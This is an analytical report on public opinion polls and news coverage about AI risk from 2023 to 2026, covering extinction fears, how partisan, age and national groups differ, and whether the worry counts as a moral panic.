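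People tend to rank other causes of human extinction above AI. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). In an earlier YouGov survey, about 70% of AI users and non-users alike were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race.

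### How wording changes the answer

Between March and September 2026, the share of Americans who appeared to fear extinction ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. One of the lower figures comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a report on a survey of 3,008 registered voters. Another comes from a March YouGov survey about technology in general. The Politico poll figures come from Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

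| Survey | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| YouGov, March–April | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
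| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Quinnipiac's wording is easy to agree with. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, because the outcome would be so bad. YouGov asks about AI actually ending the human race, and The Argument asks whether that is likely. People who answer "concerned" are therefore not predicting extinction, and most probably don't expect it.

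The option to say "not sure" accounts for some of the gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov. In YouGov's spring survey 18% chose it, while about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, about 54% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. The remaining gap could come from the wording, or from real growth in worry over five months of alarming news.

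An older poll suggests that wording matters a good deal. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Believing in a possible threat is a little different from being concerned about it. Still, about three-quarters of Americans already accepted that AI "could" be such a threat three years before Quinnipiac reported 73%, so Quinnipiac's figure alone is not evidence of a new peak.

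The Politico result has a similar weakness. Only 17% of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Most of the two-thirds in the headlines chose an answer in between, and people without a firm view often choose a word like "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to describe the same poll, and its headline presents a judgement about probability as fear. Landymore's title uses the stronger phrase "now terrified", but someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster may not be terrified, and a single poll cannot show that opinion has changed.

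YouGov's question about "a technology" is a small check on how much mentioning AI affects the answers. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should fear that a technology will end the human race as fear that AI will. Instead, the share for "a technology" was four points lower. Sampling error could explain the gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that Americans widely fear technologies other than AI.

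### Has fear of extinction risen and faded?

Fear of extinction fell by ten percentage points after the spring of 2023 and then rose almost all the way back. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, and the table combines those who were very or somewhat concerned. The first reading comes from YouGov (2023), the second from a YouGov (2023) follow-up in November, the 2024 reading from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and both 2025 readings from YouGov (2025).

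| Date | Sample | Concerned about AI ending the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov gave a margin of error of about four points for its 2025 and 2026 surveys, so the nine-point recovery between late 2024 and spring 2026 is probably real. The earlier fall is also larger than sampling error, especially since the first survey's large sample made its error small.

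YouGov's series comes closer than any other American poll on AI to showing the rise and fall of a moral panic. Its first reading came shortly after the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, so the size of the earlier rise is unknown. If concern had been 26% or more before that rise, the drop to 36% over the next twenty months reversed at least half of it, which would meet the test for volatility. By April 2026 concern had recovered to one point below the first reading, although in December 2024 it would have been fair to conclude that the extinction scare of 2023 was fading, much as Weiss-Blatt had expected.

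A change of format may have exaggerated the fall. YouGov published its 2023 results as single questions put to American adults. The surveys in 2025 and 2026 were longer and covered adult citizens, and in 2026 the extinction question came last of the thirty that YouGov published. People who have just answered questions about deepfakes and job losses may rate extinction differently from people who haven't. But the share of people telling Gallup each year that AI does more harm than good dipped and recovered in a similar way over the same years, and two pollsters asking different questions are unlikely to have found that pattern by chance.

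The fear had also begun to grow before the events that Weiss-Blatt blames. In Monmouth's surveys, more Americans were worried in January 2023 than in April 2015 that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The January survey came before the New York Times story about Bing and both open letters. Campaigners and editors may still have added to the fear that spring.

In Britain the rise looks more abrupt. YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking the question. YouGov connected the increase with ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement.

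American concern dipped after 2023 but had probably passed its 2023 level by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the overall share must have risen.

The dip is hard to explain with Grady and Castro's cycle, in which worry fades as people get used to AI. The people most familiar with AI were more worried than everyone else about it ending humanity. In the YouGov survey that covered nuclear weapons, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49% of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all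 adults. Gallup found the opposite for general worry about AI. Perhaps regular users doubt that AI does more harm than good because they find it useful, but take the idea of extinction seriously because they also find it capable.

### AI as the country's most important problem

Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In July 2026 it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four points. The table shows selected categories.

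| Problem named | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Immigration | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| High cost of living or inflation | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Economy in general | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| Healthcare | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | Under 0.5% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
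| Drugs | 1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

Gallup has no separate category for AI, so the technology category may miss some of the people who named it. Gallup might file a complaint about AI layoffs under unemployment, or put an unusual answer under "other", which made up 4% of responses in July. Even if every answer in the technology, unemployment and "other" categories had been about AI, the total would have been less than 6%, compared with the 63% of respondents who named drugs in September 1989.

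Gallup asks this question every month, so unlike the yearly polls on general worry, it would probably have detected even a spike of a few weeks between January and July. These figures predate the warnings of September 2026, so AI may have risen on the list since. By early September, AI had not displaced the economy as a concern. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results, shows 31% naming an economic problem in the survey that began on 1 September, up from 28% in July.

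This is the only comparison with the drug scare that uses the same kind of question, and it showed no sign of a panic over AI by July 2026. A fluctuation between less than 0.5% and 1% is too small to count as the second sign of concern. Evidence of that sign would have to come from news coverage.

Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the 63% or 64% who named drugs, because a prompted question doesn't limit how many things a person may worry about. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, at least 65% of respondents were concerned about each of the fifteen harms. Someone concerned about deepfakes, privacy, propaganda and weapons could also report concern about inflation, crime and nuclear war in the next survey. Gallup's question makes problems compete, because most people name only one. A few name more, which is why the answers in July added up to 133%, but only a handful of issues can reach double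 figures in the same month.

A prompted question also supplies the subject. Someone who rarely thinks about AI can hear the words "human survival", decide that the threat sounds serious and say "somewhat concerned". To name AI to Gallup, the same person would have to think of it unaided and put it ahead of the cost of living. A fair comparison from the drug scare would be the share of people in 1989 who, if asked, would have said they were concerned that drugs could ruin the country. That share might well have been above 90%, compared with 73% for AI.

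### Wide but shallow

These figures may mean that most people express worry about AI when asked, but few think about it otherwise. The best test is to ask the same people both kinds of question, as The Argument did between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that survey, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

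If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without making AI a priority, only about 2% both expected it and made AI a priority. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity put it in their top two priorities, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both shares approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on a voter's priorities.

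People who truly expected to die because of AI would probably not rank it below healthcare. Many of the 27% may have given an answer that sounded right at the time or been thinking of something centuries away. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. As evidence, they point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

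A low ranking doesn't prove that a worry is insincere, though. Only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment or climate change in July 2026, and few people would conclude that Americans don't care about either. People rarely name slow or distant dangers when asked for the most important problem "today". In Quinnipiac's September survey, 38% said they were "very" concerned about the threat to human survival, a stronger answer than politeness to an interviewer would explain.

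Shallow worry also fits the idea of a moral panic poorly. In 1989 concern about drugs displaced concern about other public problems, but concern about AI had not done so by July 2026.

### Whether a peak lies ahead

The other reading is that AI is climbing as a priority and the low figures of 2026 are an early stage. The drug scare shows that this can happen, since only 2% of Americans named drugs as the country's top problem in April 1986, three years before the peak. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to move AI up the list. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would be hurt by the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights.

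There is some evidence that AI has risen in the ranking of Americans' fears. Chapman University surveys Americans on how much they fear a long list of things. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), in October 2026 they were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future. The presenters described AI as climbing the ranks.

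The Chapman survey is more informative than a single prompted question because it names every fear on its list. If people call whatever a pollster mentions frightening, that should raise every fear equally and give AI no advantage over climate change. But respondents can report as many fears as they like. That may be why AI ranked above money troubles in this survey, while in Gallup's July survey at least twenty times as many people named the cost of living as named technology. Chapman also asked about personal fear, whereas Gallup asked about the country.

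Job loss is the most likely way for AI to go from a theoretical danger to a personal one, and Gallup and YouGov report different trends in how much workers worry about it. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers in Gallup's poll who worried about technology making their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. YouGov has asked workers whether they are concerned about losing their job, hours or, in its 2026 wording, salary because of AI. The share who were concerned was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026. Both results could be right, because Gallup asks about all technology and about jobs becoming obsolete, which is more drastic than a cut in hours. The rise in Gallup's figure is also recent, and YouGov's last poll came five months before Saad's article.

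The evidence so far suggests that worry about AI is widespread but shallow. Fear of extinction has grown since late 2024, and AI has moved up at least one ranking of fears, but as late as July 2026 hardly any Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem. The Argument's 6% is a single measurement, so it can't show a trend.

The prediction that concern will peak later is hard to test, because any low figure is compatible with a rise that has not started. Most issues below 1% in Gallup's table stay there, and the drug scare is memorable partly because it was so unusual. A real rise would probably appear first as a few consecutive months at 3% or 4% in Gallup's technology row, or as a decision by Gallup to give AI its own category.

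## Agreement across parties, ages and countries

Worry about AI is common in both American parties and every age group, but people disagree about how serious the danger is and which harm matters most. Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept agreement within one part of society as enough, but the stricter test for AI requires majorities in most large groups.

People can agree that AI is worrying without agreeing on what it threatens. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks and a Utah science teacher who was worried about children and privacy. Both could tell a pollster that they worry about AI, but a law that addressed one person's concern might not address the other's.

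### Republicans and Democrats

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) split the answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell nine points after 2023, to 50%, which puts the 2023 figure at about 59%. Tech Brew (2025) reports a Republican lead of about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, so the Republican share must have been roughly 46% in 2021.

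Worry among Republicans rose by about 13 points and then fell by nine in less than two years. A similar rise and fall across the whole country would meet the test for volatility, but Pew's total hardly moved because Democrats were becoming more worried over the same period.

Republicans may have relaxed because their party took over the White House in January 2025. In a Pew survey that March, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats trusted the European Union more, at 54%. Republicans may also have got used to AI, although Democrats had the same years to do so and did not become less worried.

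By September 2026 Democrats looked much more worried than Republicans. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Yet in July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) had found that almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The table below compares these results with others, including a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

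| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | – | 50% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | – | 37% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| Wisconsin, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% |
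| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% |

Part of the September gap comes from how strong an answer each survey counts. Wisconsin's figure includes everyone who sees AI as somewhat risky, while YouGov's includes only people who chose "very serious". If most Republicans think the risks are moderate and most Democrats think they are grave, the parties will agree in Wisconsin's survey and disagree in YouGov's. The parties could have differed in the same way when they tied in Pew's 2025 survey.

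This explanation is incomplete. If Democrats had held the same worry more strongly all along, they should also have been much more likely than Republicans to choose the strongest answer in Annenberg's survey. In June and July, 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, a difference well within sampling error. The gap was wider for particular harms. On privacy, 49% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans expected a very negative impact, but this 10-point gap is still less than half the size of YouGov's 24-point gap.

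The best evidence of a real divergence is the question about extinction that YouGov asked in both 2023 and September 2026. The share who were concerned rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. The wording can't explain why only one side changed. Liberals and conservatives are not the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, but a split this large would normally appear between the parties too.

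The timing of the split between the parties is less certain. In Annenberg's surveys, the parties differed by seven points in the spring of 2026 and five in the summer in the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, so the gap was not widening before September. The warnings that month may have alarmed Democrats more, or Republicans may have followed President Trump, who opposed slowing AI development on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. Repeating the Annenberg question after September would show whether the gap grew when the wording stayed the same.

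Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. In the summer, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties therefore wanted more regulation, despite their different levels of worry.

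AI had not become one party's issue either. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. A Fox News poll in April had found that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% preferred the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Independents, who have less reason to follow either party's leaders, were among the groups most negative about AI. In the Fox News poll, 64% of them viewed it unfavourably, compared with 61% of Democrats.

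Left and right also differ in Britain, where NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in AI across a range of uses. This makes it less likely that the American gap is only a reaction to Trump.

### Younger and older adults

In the best-known moral panics, older people were alarmed by what the young were doing, such as fighting on beaches or reading horror comics. Worry about AI in America followed this pattern in 2023 but no longer does. The table gives the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited.

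| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, the gap in concern about AI between the oldest and youngest adults shrank from 19 points to four. Almost all of the rise in concern among people over 30 came by 2023, while more than half of the rise among adults under 30 came later. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

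Among people aged 50 to 64, by contrast, concern rose by 18 points between 2021 and 2023 but had fallen back 12 points by 2026. It fell by only seven points in the first two years of the decline, too slowly to meet the volatility test, but this is the closest any of Pew's age groups came to a fading scare. However, the people in each group changed over the period. Someone aged 27 in 2021 had moved into the next group by 2026, and today's youngest adults were still at school in 2021.

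Concern about jobs is a likely reason for the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people over 65 rose from 58% to 63%. In Pew's earlier research, adults under 30 were also the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves. Most said they used chatbots, but they were as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as helped it.

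So the young seem to be worried about their own prospects and, to some extent, their own habits. This does not fit well with the idea that worry about AI is an older generation's fear of something unfamiliar. In Annenberg's summer survey, 85% of adults under 30 had used AI in the past month, compared with 66% of those over 65. Heavy users were less likely to be negative about AI's effect on the country than people who never used it (29% compared with 54%). Yet 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of those over 65, which suggests that use was not the main influence.

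Young adults appear more optimistic about AI in some polls. YouGov (2026) found in February that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI. In its September 2025 survey, 26% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a mostly positive effect on the economy, compared with 12% of older people. But in Annenberg's survey the following spring, 16% of adults under 30 expected a positive effect, compared with 21% of those over 65. Annenberg's and Pew's randomly recruited panels deserve more weight, because opt-in panels such as YouGov's are a weak guide to this age group, as Roser's Holocaust example suggests. In September 2026, AP-NORC, which also uses a randomly recruited panel, found more concern among adults under 30 than among people aged 60 or older.

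This means that the agreement between generations is broader than it was in 2023. It does not rule out a moral panic, because the five criteria apply to people of any age.

### Sex and education

Women tend to worry about AI more than men, but the gap varies by country. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 47% of women and 32% of men in Britain were more concerned than excited. In the United States, the Fox News poll found that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, which put them among the most hostile groups.

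Education has no consistent effect. In about half of the 25 countries Poushter and colleagues compared, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. But EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a University of Chicago poll in which 45% of college graduates were at least very concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people who had not finished high school. Education may have more effect on which harms people notice than on how much they worry.

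Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found that the personal characteristics it tested explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This supports the view that worry is widespread in society. However, a low figure can also result from imprecise measurement, and Pew's data on age groups show that small average differences can hide large changes over time.

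### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. The table gives results for nine of the countries, along with the share of people in each who had heard or read a lot about AI.

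| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

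The Economics Observatory points out that Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were excited than concerned. Where concern was low, people usually had mixed feelings rather than enthusiasm. In South Korea, 61% chose the middle answer, and no more than 29% of people in any country were mainly excited.

If the worry were a national panic stirred up by American campaigners and editors, it should be strongest in the United States and weaker in countries with little exposure to them. Concern was low in Germany, Japan and South Korea, as this explanation predicts, but almost as high in Italy, Brazil and Greece as in the United States. The explanation fits those three countries only if each had its own scare or imported the American one. Italy had a public dispute over AI when it banned ChatGPT in 2023, but that can't account for the concern in Brazil or Greece.

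A larger share of people in Germany and Japan than in the United States had heard a lot about AI, yet the German and Japanese figures for worry were low. This makes it harder to treat America's 50% as the natural reaction of any informed public. What people hear, whom they trust and how safe they feel in their jobs may matter more than how much they hear.

Pew's results may not be fully comparable between countries, because people may answer differently when speaking to an interviewer. Pew surveyed people mainly online in the United States and Australia, by telephone in most of Europe and face to face in several other countries. The two countries surveyed mainly online were both among the three most concerned. The criterion of concern also requires a rise in worry, which the survey cannot show because it measured each country only once. Outside the United States, YouGov found growing worry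 in Britain in September 2026.

Older adults were still more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The gap in the United States was much smaller by then, so the rise in worry among young Americans may not be part of a worldwide change.

### Agreement about the threat

Americans agree most about AI's threat to privacy. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on each of 13 areas over the next ten years. The table shows the share expecting a negative impact in seven of them. The figures for medical research come from the spring of 2026 and the rest from the summer.

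| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 63% | 43% |
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 67% | 35% |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 51% | 29% |
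| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 25% | 9% |

Majorities of both parties and all four age groups expected AI to damage privacy and children's safety online. If expecting a negative impact amounts to calling a threat serious, those two harms meet the strict test for consensus. Jobs come close, with 50% of Republicans and 50% of people over 65 expecting a negative impact. In all 13 areas, Democrats were more negative than Republicans, and adults under 30 were more negative than people over 65. Older people were often more likely to say they were unsure, which accounts for some of the age gap.

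AI's effect on the environment divides people far more, with gaps of 21 points between the parties and 32 between the youngest and oldest adults. Part of this disagreement has little to do with AI, since EPIC reported a 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over AI's environmental impact, the smallest party gap for any industry in its poll.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Labow found similar support for both goals among Democrats and Republicans. Democrats gave more weight to the environment, and Republicans to competition with countries such as China. Wanting human control is a weak sign of fear, because someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe could still consider human control important.

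Many people who agree that AI will cause job losses expect other people to lose their jobs. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found that people generally expected AI to raise unemployment, but most people in North America and Europe did not expect it to replace them in the next few years. A minority in each country feared for their own jobs. In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, with 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried.

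People agree less about the more extreme dangers. Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were divided over whether they worried more about autonomous agents or about people misusing AI. Concern about extinction was a majority view among liberals but not among conservatives.

The drug scare had a much narrower subject. Americans in 1989 could disagree about whether to punish or treat drug users and still mean the same thing by "the drug problem." Worry about AI combines several fears, including some that most people share and some held mainly by one party or generation. This mix may help the worry last, because a person who stops fearing extinction can still worry about jobs.

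## The amount and tone of news coverage of AI risk

News coverage of AI grew about sixfold in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a larger share of it used language about danger. The share that discussed human extinction remained small. Later trends are less clear because the available counts stop by the end of 2024.

The amount of AI coverage, the share of it that is negative and the amount about catastrophe can change independently. A newspaper that prints six times as many articles about chatbots will probably print more about their dangers, even if its tone has not changed.

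### How content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers systematically count what texts contain. They choose a set of outlets and a period, search for certain words, and remove duplicates and irrelevant articles. They then count the remaining articles or sort ("code") them into categories such as "optimistic" or "about job loss".

The choice of search term greatly affects how many articles a study finds. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman searched twelve news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and retrieved 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Software then removed those in which AI was not a central topic, leaving 8,924. A search for only the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" will miss relevant articles, such as those that mention only ChatGPT.

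People or software can do the coding. Researchers check human coders by giving two people the same articles and measuring how often they agree. They check software by comparing its labels with human ones. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that the software flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect score is 1, and Piper and Pearman's filter scored 0.85.

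### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is one of the longest records of AI coverage. It analyzes over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI, drawn from more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

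AI's share of the newspaper's articles reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period and remained more common during the climb. But fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles compared with the 1980s, and worry about job losses also increased sharply.

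The evidence on loss of control is thin, with only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers who read each paragraph marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, 81% of those marked did express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the one-worker rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 40 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. A steady error rate would not create a rising trend, but with so few mentions, a handful of articles can change a year's result.

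Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion. As a check, they trained software to recognise fear of losing control of AI and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise. Reddit users are not typical of the public, though, and polls found general pessimism almost the same in 2015 as in 1987, despite the surge in coverage after 2009.

The amount of coverage had also fallen at least one other time before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier studies, most of which found rapid growth in coverage from around 2014 to 2016 and a mainly positive tone. One of these studies, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that reporting in four British and American outlets had declined since 2018.

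Much of this earlier coverage was business news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

### The jump after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a 6.4-fold increase. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise, which these averages do not support.

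The test for concern requires news coverage to at least double, and coverage of danger is more relevant to it than coverage of AI in general. The number of articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377, which easily passes the test. Most of that increase came from growth in AI news overall. The share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but if it had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 such articles a month.

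The size of the jump is less certain than its direction because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before ChatGPT's release, which seems too few for such a large outlet. But even BuzzFeed, one of the sites with a smaller increase, published about three times as many articles as before. Together with the 14-point rise in Pew's polls, the increase in coverage means worry about AI in 2023 meets the criterion of concern.

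News coverage of ChatGPT began to rise about two months after its release. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, counted mentions of ChatGPT in online and television news for CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, around when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily, led by the business channel CNBC. Within six months of its release, ChatGPT was receiving about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021.

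The timing was similar in a larger collection of 24,827 articles from 703 outlets, which Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted by topic in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. Articles about companies' technology spiked in two weeks of February 2023, just after the Google and Microsoft announcements. Articles about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of large technology companies. The surge of early 2023 therefore began largely as news about products, and news about risk and regulation peaked later.

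### How negative the coverage was

Estimates of the share of AI coverage that is negative range from about 6% to 45%, partly because researchers measure different things. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), included in the table, used a language model to find articles that reported at least one harm from AI.

| Study | Articles | What it counted | Share |
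|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | 703 outlets, January 2018–November 2023 | Negative tone | 6% |
| Piper and Pearman | North American outlets, January 2022–September 2024 | Negative tone | 33% |
| Allaham and colleagues | 27 countries, January 2022–October 2024 | At least one harm from AI | 38% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 popular sites, December 2022–May 2023 | Danger-related language | 45% |

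The share of negative articles in journalism is probably higher than 6%. About one article in eight in Xian and colleagues' collection came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute press releases. Their software was also trained to judge tone using tweets, and it classified only 74% of tweets correctly in tests. Newspapers usually report bad news in more restrained language than people use in angry tweets, so the software may have classified some negative articles as neutral.

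The 45% figure has the opposite weakness. Danger-related language includes words about crime, weapons and deception, so an article about software that catches fraudsters could count as danger-related even though AI is the remedy. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore had two people read 400 of the sentences, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% according to one reader, 31% according to the other) and about two thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%).

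This suggests that the tone changed more than the seven-point rise in danger-related language implies. Much of the change came from specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But sentences about vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This is fairly strong evidence that popular news sites became both more interested in AI and more alarmed about it in early 2023.

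Headlines may have changed similarly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety" in newspaper headlines and found that it rose after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of regional newspapers.

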